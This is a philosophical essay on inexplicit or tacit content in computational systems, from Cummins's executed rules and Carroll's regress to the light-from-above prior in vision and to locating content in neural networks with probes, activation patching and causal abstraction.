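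Someone who counts every skill as knowledge will find this too strict, and can say that CHESS knows how to open a game. Calling the skill knowledge makes little difference, provided that she does not expect CHESS to draw conclusions from the rule or reconsider it. Cummins held that by executing the rule, CHESS does have information that we can state in a proposition, and that this information is in whatever physical structure enables CHESS to run the program.

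### Why a system cannot store every rule

A designer cannot avoid executed rules by storing every rule and having the system look each one up before following it. Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why. The Tortoise accepts two premises of a proof in Euclid: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it refuses to accept that the two sides are equal to each other until Achilles writes down a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this premise too, then asks why it should accept the conclusion on the basis of all three. Achilles has to add a fourth premise, that if those three are true, so is the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end.

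FIXIT would have the same problem if it had (R) in memory and nothing else. To act on (R), it needs something like this rule:

(M) If the condition of a stored rule is met, carry out its action.

If the designer puts (M) in memory next to (R), FIXIT still does nothing, because it has to apply (M) to (R). Storing another rule about how to apply (M) would not help, since FIXIT would have to apply that rule too. The regress ends only if FIXIT executes some rule, meaning that it follows the rule without looking it up.

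Carroll's regress refutes the view that a system could store all its rules, but it gives no reason to think that any particular rule, such as (R) or the queen rule, is executed. As Weatherson (2009) pointed out in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, Carroll showed that not all rules can be premises but said little about which rules there must be. Carroll's argument is consistent with there being just one, the rule that takes us from P and "if P, then Q" to Q. Similarly, FIXIT could execute (M) alone and keep everything it has about appliances in memory. An engineer would have to examine the system to find out which rules it executes.

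Fodor and Pylyshyn, two of the firmest defenders of symbolic data structures, accepted this. In 1986 the connectionist James McClelland and four colleagues had described the traditional approach as treating knowledge as a body of rules for processing mechanisms to consult. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the traditional, or classical, theory had no such commitment. They cited Carroll and said that classical theorists agreed on only one thing about rules, that some of the causes of rule-following behaviour must be implicit. They considered it an empirical question which rules people represent, and said that classical theorists had argued about it for decades.

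Fodor had already allowed for hard-wired rules in his reply to Dennett. He and Pylyshyn said that engineers can hard-wire even a classical machine's entire program, as long as the machine does not need to modify or examine it. This fits Cummins's remark that a system can alter its own productions only if it stores them. A classical machine does have to represent its data, the symbols that it transforms. A parser, for example, must build explicit descriptions of sentences, but on the classical theory it may or may not contain an explicit grammar.

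Fodor and Pylyshyn used the same point against an argument about innate knowledge. David Rumelhart and McClelland had found it implausible that newborns have elaborate systems of symbols and the machinery to interpret them, and argued that babies would need neither if innate knowledge consisted of prewired connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that a classical theorist can say the same thing, because classical machines do not require explicit rules. They thought the only damaging discovery would be a psychological process that does consult stored rules. This would embarrass connectionists, whose networks have no symbols in which to write rules down, unless they first used a network to build a classical machine.

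Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with Cummins that much of what determines a system's behaviour may be absent from its data structures. Cummins went further and called a hard-wired rule a kind of content, which their argument does not require.

### Does running the program make the rule explicit?

The philosopher Paul Skokowski argued in *Can Computers Carry Content "Inexplicitly"?* (1994) that a computer does not get inexplicit content by executing a rule. As he described Cummins's proposal, a computer interprets and implements the explicit rules in its program to form a chess-playing device, which then executes the rules in a way that exhibits them inexplicitly. He thought no such device could exist, because interpreting and implementing the rules produces explicit representations of the very content that Cummins called inexplicit.

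The objection is easy to see if CHESS runs on an ordinary computer, where the queen rule may be a line of text in a file. An interpreter, a program that reads and carries out instructions one by one, loads this line, separates the condition from the action, tests whether it is early in the game and starts the routine that moves the queen. An engineer could find the rule in memory, and if she deleted it, CHESS would stop bringing its queen out early. It therefore seems odd to say that nothing in the machine represents the rule.

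Cummins had already replied to this objection in 1986. He agreed that the program might be on a disk, but said it is a representation to the interpreter and the operating system, not to CHESS. The program file is a database for the interpreter. CHESS can execute its program without representing it because a quite different system does represent it.

The distinction between the interpreter and CHESS is real, even though they are in the same machine and share the same memory chips, because they can use different information. The interpreter has access to the line about the queen, but the routines CHESS uses to evaluate positions do not. By Cummins's conditions, the interpreter doesn't believe the rule either, because it processes the line just as it would a line from a payroll program and draws no conclusions about chess from it.

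Fodor and Pylyshyn described the same arrangement in abstract terms. A Turing machine is a simple idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Alan Turing proved that there is a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other. It needs an explicit description of the other machine's rules, but the simulated machine may have no description of its own rules.

Skokowski is partly right, even given this reply. Content is inexplicit in a system if nothing tokened in that system has it, and the whole computer is also a system. The rule about the queen is tokened in the computer but not in CHESS, so anyone who calls the rule inexplicit has to specify the system.

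The hardwired case is harder for Skokowski. Suppose an engineer builds CHESS entirely out of circuits. A counter tracks the number of moves, and one wire carries a signal until the counter reaches ten. Another wire carries a signal whenever the queen has a safe square to go to. Both wires lead to a gate, which starts the mechanism that moves the queen when both signals are present. The counter represents how far the game has gone. But the machine contains no text of the rule for an interpreter to read, and no other part of it treats the gate as a symbol. Cummins said that in a hardwired machine the program is merely "embodied" and no longer represented.

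If Skokowski replied that the gate explicitly represents the rule because it implements it, then by the same standard a rubber band would explicitly represent the rule that it should stretch when someone pulls it. Philosophers disagree about what makes content explicit. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) criticized both the classical computational theory's answer and a rival answer based on a procedural conception of information. But if every device explicitly represented whatever it was built to do, we could no longer use "explicit" to mark the real difference between FIXIT with (R) in memory and FIXIT with (R) as an instruction.

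An ordinary computer also contains hardwired rules. The interpreter is itself a program, and if another program interprets it, something must execute that program too. The chain ends with the processor's circuits, which respond to instructions without using stored rules for how to do so. Carroll's regress shows that some level must work this way. Skokowski's objection therefore holds only in a restricted form. When CHESS runs on a general-purpose computer, a rule that is inexplicit in CHESS may be explicit in the computer, but it doesn't follow that every executed rule is represented somewhere in the machine that executes it.

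The rubber band still poses a problem for Cummins. He used it to show that executing a rule is not believing it, and did not mean that a rubber band has information about stretching, but he said little about why CHESS has information about queens. Terence Horgan and John Tienson suggested a possible difference in a 1988 description of the classical view, quoted in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*. They wrote that the rules need not be in the system as data structures, but must be general and systematic enough, and related to one another in the right way, to constitute a program. The queen rule can be part of a program because its condition is something CHESS represents and its action changes the position to which other rules apply, whereas the rubber band has nothing comparable.

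In *Structural Content* (2004), Skokowski later defended another kind of unrepresented content, found in connections that a system acquires by learning. The system does not explicitly use this content in practical reasoning, but given its current beliefs and desires, the connection helps to cause its behaviour, and the content helps to explain that behaviour. This view is compatible with his earlier paper, which was about computers that execute rules. It also distinguishes learned connections from rubber bands, which have no history of learning. It would not support attributing content to the gate in the hardwired version of CHESS, which an engineer installed.

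## Tests for whether structure carries content

Cummins's claim about executed rules seems to apply to too many things. If executing a rule is enough to give CHESS content about queens, his rubber band carries the content "if pulled, stretch". Stones would carry content too, since Cummins mentioned masses and the rule COALESCE WITH OTHER MASSES in the same passage. If everything that behaves regularly has content, saying CHESS has content about queens adds nothing to a description of how it plays.

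Cummins did not intend this conclusion. He used the band to make a point about belief, and he assumed that CHESS, unlike the band, is a cognitive system. But he gave no test for telling them apart.

### Ramsey on tacit representation

The philosopher William Ramsey turned this problem into a general objection in his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Its fifth chapter, *Tacit representation and its problems*, discusses the idea that a system's dispositions are closely linked to knowledge that it represents "inexplicitly" or "tacitly". This idea had become more popular with connectionism. A network may contain no separate item for each piece of knowledge it seems to have, so researchers often say the knowledge is spread over the whole network.

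Ramsey thought that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it functions as one. *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau 2011), a review of Ramsey's book, quotes his comparison with a biologist who claims to have found a pump in some organism. When colleagues ask how it pumps, she says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. That sounds more like a sponge, so she is wrong to call it a pump. In Ramsey's view, people who talk of tacit representation make the same mistake. They point out that a system is disposed to respond correctly, but such a disposition does not by itself represent anything. If it did, a photocopier would know how to collate paper, and a vase would represent the fact that it breaks when hit hard. *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez 2009) quotes Ramsey's description of tacit states as just "non representational dispositional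 states".

In *Representation in classical computational theories*, an earlier chapter of the book, Ramsey called it a mistake to think that computational symbols must match our ordinary notion of a mental state to count as representations. Cummins had rejected the same assumption. So Ramsey's complaint about tacit states was not that they are unlike beliefs.

Cummins can reply that he claimed CHESS has the content of the queen rule without representing it, so Ramsey's demand to know how something functions as a representation does not apply. He wasn't entirely consistent about this. In the conclusion of his 1986 paper he once wrote of "inexplicit representation", and he said that directions to his house in some sense represent him as living in a certain place. But his considered view is clear enough, and on that view he and Ramsey agree that an executed rule is not a representation.

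The reply is only a partial answer, because Ramsey could ask the same question about content. If we can say that the fault-finder checks capacitors only after the power supply has passed a test, what do we add by saying that the fault-finder then has the content that the supply works?

We also consider what the success of the next step depends on. If an engineer replaces the voltage test with an equally good test of the supply, the capacitor routine will work as well as before. If she replaces it with a test of the indicator lamp, the routine will start to misdiagnose circuits, even though the program still performs one test and then checks the capacitors. Someone could predict this difference from knowing that the routine relies on a working supply, but not from knowing only the order of the steps. No later step relies on a rubber band's stretching in this way.

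Some of Ramsey's critics thought that his demand would also exclude the representations he accepted. These were internal models that share the structure of some domain and that a system uses in place of the domain. Tonneau objected that a paper map is a representation because somebody uses it as one, and that there is no such person inside the brain. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez argued that if Ramsey's favoured representations need a cognitive agent to use them, they fail his test just as tacit ones do. If these critics are right, the chess matrix POS may have no better claim to content than the queen rule. That would not help Cummins, because it would remove the explicit content without distinguishing CHESS from a rubber band.

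### How content in structure can be false

An important difference between content and mere regularity is that content can be false. If a planet departed from Kepler's laws, that would show the laws were inaccurate, but the planet would not have made an error. If CHESS or the fault-finder has content, there should be some way for it to be wrong.

Dretske's notion of information doesn't allow this. In his 1981 book, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. Cummins used Dretske's phrase when he said that the fault-finder's state "carries the information that the power supply is OK". But suppose that 100 of 1,000 circuits have dead power supplies, and the test wrongly passes one of these. The program then reaches the instruction to check the capacitors 901 times, and the probability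 that the supply works, given that the program has reached the instruction, is 900/901. So on Dretske's definition, the program's position carries no information that the supply works, even in the 900 cases in which it does. On Cummins's broader usage, it carries the same content all 901 times, and the content is false once.

Cummins's usage suits engineers better, since no real test is perfect. But it raises a question that Dretske's avoids. If a perfect correlation does not fix the content, why is the content "the supply works" rather than "the supply has passed the test"? The second is true all 901 times, so if it were the content, the program would never be in error.

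The answer depends on the next step, the capacitor routine, which gives correct diagnoses if the supply works, whether or not the supply has passed a test. The error is a mismatch between what the earlier steps guarantee and what the later step requires. An engineer could remove it by improving the test or by rewriting the routine to handle a dead supply.

The directions can fail even if nothing in the program is faulty. When parked cars send the visitor to the bus depot, the error is a mismatch between the program and the streets. The error also depends on Cummins having meant her to reach his house. If she had chosen each turn by tossing a coin, she might have arrived at the same depot, but she would have had no false information.

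In both cases the standard comes from what something is for. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, built a definition of tacit belief on this idea. Suppose an organism has a trait that performs its function properly only under certain conditions. The organism tacitly believes that those conditions hold if it has no state whose function is to switch the trait on only when they do. If it has such a state, the belief is explicit. The definition excludes the planets, because their orbits have no function.

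It also explains why we compare a system with the rule it is meant to follow rather than with what it happens to do. Chandler took an example from the connectionist Paul Smolensky, who had described a network that solves circuit problems. Trained on a limited set of examples, such a network might give 5.9 volts for a current of 2 amps through a resistance of 3 ohms. Ohm's law requires 6. Any output would fit the network's own input-output mapping exactly, but we say this one is wrong by 0.1 volts because the network's function is to conform to Ohm's law.

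Chandler suggested that CHESS has a tacit desire to get its queen out early, because someone designed it to do so. That does not fit Cummins's version in which the early queen moves are a side effect of a rule for scoring moves. Nobody designed that program to bring out its queen, so doing so isn't its function. But its programmer did design the scoring rule for the middle game and endgame, and nothing in the program restricts the rule to those stages. By Chandler's definition, CHESS therefore tacitly believes that the opening is over, which is false for the first few moves of every game. "Belief" is too strong by Cummins's standards, but the content seems right.

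The definition fits the fault-finder less well. The power-supply test has exactly the job of letting the capacitor check begin only when the supply works, so Chandler would count that content as explicit, even though no token in the system carries it. Chandler therefore draws the line between tacit and explicit content differently from Cummins.

Requiring a function also doesn't completely rule out the rubber band. An office rubber band has the function of holding papers together, and it works only if the room isn't cold enough to make the rubber brittle. Yet it seems absurd to say that a band left in a freezer carries the false content that the room is warm. A function gives us a standard of success and failure, but many things can fail without having been wrong about anything. Tonneau reports that Ramsey made a similar point about a gun's firing pin, which gunsmiths deliberately put there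 to connect the trigger with the shot, but which doesn't represent anything.

Chandler mentions a stricter condition from a later book by Dretske, who allowed tacit beliefs only where they connect states that already have content. In Dretske's example, a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. One of its internal states indicates the light and another indicates hunger, but none means that pressing the lever will bring food. Dretske said that the rat believes this tacitly. A rubber band fails the condition because neither the pull nor the stretch has content. The queen rule passes because CHESS applies it to its representation of the game. The fault-finder passes if its test produces a reading that stands for a voltage.

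This is probably the best reply to the rubber-band objection available to Cummins, since each of his examples involves some representations. But the stricter condition seems to exclude a fungus Chandler describes, which traps roundworms by tightening a loop when a worm rubs against it. Chandler says that the fungus wants to kill and eat the worm, but at most one state in it indicates anything, and nothing in it stands for a goal. Chandler doubted that Dennett would accept such a condition. People who are content to explain the fungus by its chemistry and evolution, though, will not mind excluding it.

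### Dennett's three categories and Kirsh's limit on time

In his 1982 paper *Styles of Mental Representation*, Dennett divided content into explicit, implicit and tacit. Information is explicit in a system if there is a physically structured object in the right functional place, such as a formula or string, an interpretation for it, and a mechanism for reading it. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system stores explicitly. Tacit information is neither stored explicitly nor implied by anything that is, but it still helps to explain what the system does. According to Chandler, Dennett's main example was a pocket calculator, which works according to the rules of arithmetic without reading them from a stored representation.

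An engineer could apply these definitions to a fault-finder by looking for different things in memory:

| What is in memory during the capacitor check | Status of "the supply works" |
|---|---|
| the entry SUPPLY WORKS, which other routines can read | explicit |
| the entries "voltage is 5.1" and "any supply above 5 volts works" | implicit |
| nothing about the supply | tacit, if the content helps to explain what the program does |

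Dennett's "implicit" is therefore much narrower than Cummins's "inexplicit". In another way it is too broad, because what a system stores implies an unlimited number of things, most of which the system will never work out. Chandler doubted that implicit information could explain anything unless the system could derive it. In the second row, for example, the content can affect the program's behaviour only if some routine combines the two entries.

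The table identifies explicit content fairly well, but the difficult cases all fall in its last row. The engineer can look in memory and establish that a content is absent, but this doesn't show that the system still has the content, since a rubber band has nothing in memory either. Dennett admitted that he had given only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition" of "tacit", meaning a definition by examples.

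The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that how explicit information is depends on how readily a system can use it. He would have objected to an engineer judging explicitness by looking for strings in memory. As Chandler describes the proposal, information is explicit only if it can be extracted in constant time, meaning that the time needed does not grow. Suppose that a fault-finder records the result of every test in a list, in no particular order. To find out whether the supply passed, it may have to read every entry, which means 10,000 entries after 10,000 tests. The result is written in the list in plain words, but by Kirsh's standard it is not explicit there. If the program instead keeps the result in its own variable, it can retrieve it in one step, however many tests it has done.

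Kirsh's standard awkwardly implies that a thought written as a formula in Fodor's inner language may not be explicit until a system has analysed it, because long formulas take longer to analyse than short ones. Chandler didn't think this mattered much, because the information becomes explicit once the system has extracted it and put it to use.

Kirsh's standard is harder to apply to content carried by the state of control. In the version with nothing in memory, the capacitor routine uses the fact that the supply works, and it takes no time to look that fact up. If only readiness counted, this would be the most explicit content in the system. But it is ready for only one purpose. A routine that prints a report for the customer could not use it unless a programmer gave that routine its own place in the flow of control. So a usable version of Kirsh's test has to take into account which processes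 can access a content, as well as how quickly.

### Evans and Davies on common causes

Neither test can determine which content a structure has when several would fit the system's behaviour equally well. The philosopher Gareth Evans addressed this problem in a 1981 paper about knowing a language without being able to state its rules, and Martin Davies later developed Evans's answer.

Evans imagined a language with ten names, ten predicates and no other words. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. Suppose that "a" names Ann, "b" names Ben, "F" means "is tall" and "G" means "is asleep". One theory of the language has 100 axioms, one for each sentence:

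- "Fa" is true if and only if Ann is tall.
- "Ga" is true if and only if Ann is asleep.
- "Fb" is true if and only if Ben is tall.

It continues in this way for the other 97 sentences. Another theory has only 21 axioms. Ten specify what the names refer to, for instance that "a" refers to Ann. Ten specify what the predicates apply to, for instance that "F" applies to tall things. The last is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to what its name refers to. The axioms for "a" and "F", together with the last axiom, imply that "Fa" is true if and only if Ann is tall.

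The two theories agree about every sentence. A speaker who understands all 100 sentences will behave in accordance with both, even if she has never heard of either. Evans argued that there can still be a fact about which one she tacitly knows, because her abilities may have different causes. If the 100-axiom theory is true of her, a separate state underlies her understanding of each sentence. If the 21-axiom theory is true of her, a single state underlies her understanding of all ten sentences that contain "a", another her understanding of the ten that contain "F", and so on.

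The difference shows up when the speaker learns or forgets something. Suppose a brain injury destroys the state she uses to understand "a". If she has one state for each name and predicate, she loses all ten sentences that contain "a". If she has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, destroying any one of them loses her only one sentence. Learning differs in the same way. When someone teaches her an eleventh name by explaining one sentence that contains it, a speaker with separate states gains only that sentence, while a speaker with the other structure can understand the name with all ten predicates. Davies put the requirement more generally, saying that where a theory uses the same axiom to derive several results, the same causal factor should be at work in the speaker's corresponding abilities.

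Engineers can apply this test to machines. Suppose a fault-finding program has five routines, each for a different kind of component, such as capacitors or resistors, and all five rely on the power supply. If the program tests the supply once, at the start, a fault in that test will affect all five routines, whereas if it runs a separate test before each routine, a fault in one test will affect only the routine that follows it. In the first design, a single piece of structure carries, for all five routines, the content that the supply works.

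Evans and Davies's test does not exclude rubber bands. The same rubber explains why a band stretches a little under a small pull and more under a larger one, so one structure underlies a whole family of responses. Evans and Davies were asking which of several sets of rules a speaker tacitly knows, and they could assume that she understood the sentences. Their test helps to decide what content a structure carries once there is another reason, such as Dretske's condition, to think it carries any.

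Even then it may not select just one content. In *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, Balcarras argues that if knowing a grammar is a matter of being in a computational state with a certain functional role, then anyone who meets the conditions for knowing one grammar also meets them for many grammars that conflict with it. The argument is about natural languages, but it resembles the problem of direct interpretation that Cummins could not solve in 1989. The common-cause test can still rule out many candidates. In Evans's language, a speaker who loses ten sentences together is clearly not relying on 100 separate states, even if more than one theory fits the structure she does have.

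### The assumption that light comes from above

A well-studied example from human vision shows how the tests work when nobody has designed the system or can read its program. Most people who look at a picture of a grey disc, bright at the top and dark at the bottom, see a bump. If they turn the picture upside down, they see a dent. The picture fits either shape, since a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below would look the same. Psychologists say that the visual system assumes that light comes from above. They call this assumption a prior because it favours one interpretation before any evidence from the particular picture.

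Psychologists have used training to change people's assumption that light comes from above. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) used touch to show observers which shapes were bumps and which were dents. *Re-learning the light source prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004) reports that the felt shapes fitted a light source 30° to one side of the direction the observers had been assuming. After training, the assumed direction had shifted slightly towards the new one. The shift also appeared in a different task, judging how light or dark a surface was.

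Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, repeated the training with a similar procedure to find out what drives the learning. To measure each observer's prior, they showed pictures of four shaded discs to one eye and asked whether a marked disc went in or out. Each observer made 192 judgements, eight for each of 24 orientations of the disc. During training, observers explored the four shapes with a finger attached to a device that pushed back as a solid object would. They then judged a single shape by sight before touching it.

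The three groups of observers differed in the feedback they received:

| Feedback | Observers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| touch only | 11 | significant learning on the first day |
| touch, with depth visible to both eyes throughout | 11 | significantly less learning, and none detectable on the first day |
| depth visible to both eyes from time to time, without touch | 10 | about as much learning as with touch only |

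The observers with the most information learned least. To explain this, Adams and colleagues suggested that people learn when they first see a shape wrongly and then have to correct themselves, which they called an "oops" factor. Observers who could see the true depth from the start never made the mistake.

The researchers measured the prior by fitting a simple model. Let θ be the direction of the disc's bright side, measured from the top. If the disc is a bump, the light must come from θ, and if it is a dent, from the opposite direction. The model gives each light direction φ a probability in proportion to e^(κ cos(φ − μ)), where μ is the direction that the observer finds most likely and κ measures how strongly she favours it. If bumps and dents are otherwise equally likely, the probability that she will see a bump is

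P(bump) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2κ cos(θ − μ))).

If κ = 1 and a disc's bright side is 105° from the top, slightly below the horizontal, an observer who expects light from directly overhead (μ = 0°) sees a bump 37 per cent of the time. If training moved μ by the full 30° towards the bright side, she would see one 63 per cent of the time. The model explained on average 92 per cent of the variation in the observers' judgements.

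The fitted μ is a number in the psychologists' model, and the good fit does not show that the visual system stores that number. A system could produce the same judgements if its connections for "bright above" simply had more influence on seeing bumps. The prior would then be like an executed rule, and Dennett would call it tacit.

The effect of training doesn't settle the matter either. Adams and colleagues concluded that the prior is not hard-wired, meaning that it is not fixed for life. Their finding doesn't show where or in what form the brain holds this assumption, so it doesn't establish that the visual system represents the direction of light. A program has to store its own rules to examine and rewrite them, but learning can change a rule without any process that reads it. If small adjustments to the connections between neurons gradually give more influence to a slightly different direction,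 the assumption changes even though the system never represented it.

The training does provide good evidence that the prior is more than a rubber band's disposition. A band stretched too often also changes its behaviour, but the change doesn't correct anything. In the experiments, the prior moved towards the direction that would have made what the observers saw agree with what they felt. So the prior can be wrong, and the visual system changes it in response to errors it causes. The prior also meets Dretske's condition if the visual system represents the shading it receives and the shapes it arrives at, as most vision scientists suppose.

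Whether people are aware of the assumption has little bearing on whether it is explicit. Steiner warned against treating content as implicit just because it is unconscious, since much of what the visual system explicitly represents may never reach consciousness. The tests of Kirsh and of Evans and Davies are more useful, because both lead to experiments on how widely the assumption is available. If one structure underlies several visual abilities, training one of them should change the others. The shift in lightness judgements fits this prediction. But *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* reports that, after training with touch, observers changed their assumption about light when they judged shapes but not when they searched for an odd shape among others. The same training did affect another assumption in the search task, that objects are more likely to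 be convex, so the lack of change in the light assumption was not simply because training cannot affect search.

These results suggest that shape and lightness judgements have a common source, and that fast visual search may have a separate one. All three could still share a source if search responds to it too weakly for the experiment to detect a small shift. The assumption can also vary with the circumstances. In *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, observers learned within a few hours to expect red light from roughly overhead and green light from a direction shifted by 10°. Their visual systems might have stored a direction for each colour, or might have started using colour as one more input to the process that interprets shading. The common-cause test could help decide between these explanations, for example by checking whether later training under red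 light also moves the direction that people expect under green.

It is also unclear whether this content belongs to the person or to her visual system. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, considers someone who says the light is coming from below but whose visual system interprets the shading as if it came from above. Some philosophers say she has both beliefs, one for guiding her vision and one for more general purposes. Others attribute only the belief she states to her, and attribute the assumption that light comes from above to her visual system. Cummins's conditions for belief favour the second description. If she knows the lamp is on the floor and still sees dents as bumps, her knowledge has not corrected the assumption, and she cannot use the assumption as a premise to work out where the lamp is.

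## How content can be located in a neural network

Nobody can tell by examining a person's brain how it holds the assumption about light. An artificial network is easy to inspect, because the computer running it stores every weight and activation as a number. But it is hard to know what the numbers mean, partly because, as Cummins noted in 1989, the items that have content in a distributed network are not the items the network computes with.

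Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to show what he meant. It takes four inputs, x1 to x4, which we can suppose are always 0 or 1. It answers "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. For the first pair it has two hidden units, with the activations

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),

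where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both activations are 0, the first pair matches. One zero is not enough to show a match, since h1 is also 0 when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. So the content "the first pair matches" belongs to the two activations together. But the network never processes them as one item, because every unit in the next layer weights h1 and h2 separately.

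According to Cummins, connectionists still regard such patterns as symbols but deny that they are data structures. He added that a distributed network has no obvious way to use a grammar in its symbols. A parser can move a noun phrase because its program operates on the phrase as a unit, but a distributed network has no such operation.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used a slightly larger network to argue that the problem extends to belief. Their network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of 16 digits, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above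 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. The trained network then correctly classified two new propositions, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

Everything this network has learned is in its 68 weights and five biases, but none of these numbers by itself stores the fact that dogs have fur. In the coding that Ramsey and colleagues chose, the thirteenth input unit is on for fur, fleas, legs and fins, which together occur in ten of the 16 propositions. Any weight on a connection from that unit therefore contributes to ten different answers, and the four features have nothing obvious in common that the weight could stand for. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that "no distinct state or part of the network" represents any particular proposition.

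They then trained a second network on the same propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a database, the extra proposition would be an extra entry. The second network differed from the first in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the fact about fish.

Ramsey and colleagues thought this conflicted with the ordinary conception of belief. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. He could conclude from either belief that the butler's story is a lie. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief led him to this conclusion, and that he could have used one without the other. But the network uses the same weights to judge every proposition. Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if human memory works this way, then eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, is true. *Folk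 psychology and cognitive architecture* calls theirs the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism.

Several critics replied that the separate states are in the activations. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues answered that an activation pattern lasts only while the network is processing the input, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Other critics suggested that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but saw no way to say that one was active in a given episode while another was not.

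These answers are good if the question is whether the patterns are beliefs. But a representation doesn't have to be a belief, and the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12 may well represent the proposition that the network is currently judging. The pattern cannot store the information that the proposition is true, because the network also produces a pattern for "Fish have legs", a proposition it rejects.

The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the network has no lasting representation with just the content that dogs have fur, but not that the network lacks this content. The weights as a whole explain why the network answers correctly. If they carry the content, they do so inexplicitly, much as a program carries a rule that it executes. Ramsey and colleagues themselves quote the connectionist Paul Smolensky, who said that the connection strengths play the role of the program in a conventional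 computer. Ramsey's later objection that a mere disposition represents nothing is compatible with this description.

Some philosophers count the weights as representations. In *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, Simms (2004) calls one such view, developed by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, "Weight State Semantics", and contrasts it with "State Space Semantics", which locates content in activations. On O'Brien and Opie's view, the weights of the small network might be one representation of all 16 propositions at once. The content would then be explicit in a sense, but a belief about dogs would still have no separate representation from which to inherit its content.

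### Reading activations and changing them

Most current methods for finding content in networks examine the activations. For example, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact from another network's activations. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a number, add the products and compare the sum with a threshold. In the matching network, a probe that reports a match whenever h1 + h2 is less than 0.5 is always right about the first pair.

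What a probe finds depends partly on the probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct, using

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the input).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The paper calls this measure decoder-relative, because a restricted decoder can miss information that a better one would find. But no decoder can recover what the layer has discarded. The matching network has the same activations for 0, 0 as for 1, 1, so nobody could tell from h1 and h2 which of these inputs it received. A very powerful probe can err in the opposite direction, by memorising the answers or working them out itself.

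A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. Someone could train a second probe to report from h1 alone whether x1 is larger than x2, and it would never be wrong. But every unit in the next layer weights h1 and h2 equally, so the rest of the network responds only to their sum, and the answer doesn't depend on which input was larger. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines what neural activity represents by what one can recover from it, and on that definition the activations represent which input is larger. Cummins's later work on unexploited content also allows this, but a theory that ties content to use does not.

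To find out whether a network uses a content, researchers change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the matching network receives 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is "no". An engineer then runs it on 0, 0, 1, 1 and records that h1 and h2 are both 0. She repeats the first run but sets h1 and h2 to 0. The answer changes to "yes", as it should if the rest of the network uses those activations as a signal that the first pair matches. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. If she had instead swapped the first run's values of h1 and h2, as if x2 were the larger input, the answer would have stayed "no".

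The experiment is better evidence of representation than the probe was, because it shows that the activations play the role their supposed content implies. But it doesn't settle exactly what they represent. When every input is 0 or 1, two inputs match exactly when their sum is even, so the same results would also support the content "x1 + x2 is even". To distinguish these contents, the engineer would have to try other numbers, such as 0 and 2, which don't match but have an even sum.

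Probing and changing the activations can both miss content in the weights. To train a probe, a researcher needs examples in which the fact in question holds and examples in which it doesn't. She could train one on the network of Ramsey and colleagues to detect whether the current proposition is true, but not to detect that the network has stored the fact that dogs have fur, because the network has stored it on every run. A probe that always output "stored", whatever the activations, would be right every time. Changing the activations doesn't help much either, because it affects a single run and leaves the weights unchanged. To study what the weights carry, she has to alter them or compare networks with different training.

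### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

Causal abstraction extends interventions from single contents to whole algorithms. The hypothesis might be that the matching network works in three steps: it finds out whether the first pair matches, finds out whether the second pair matches, and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues use two maps to make such a hypothesis precise. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, for instance by translating "h1 = h2" as "the first pair matches". The other map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

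τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network and H is the algorithm. In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that.

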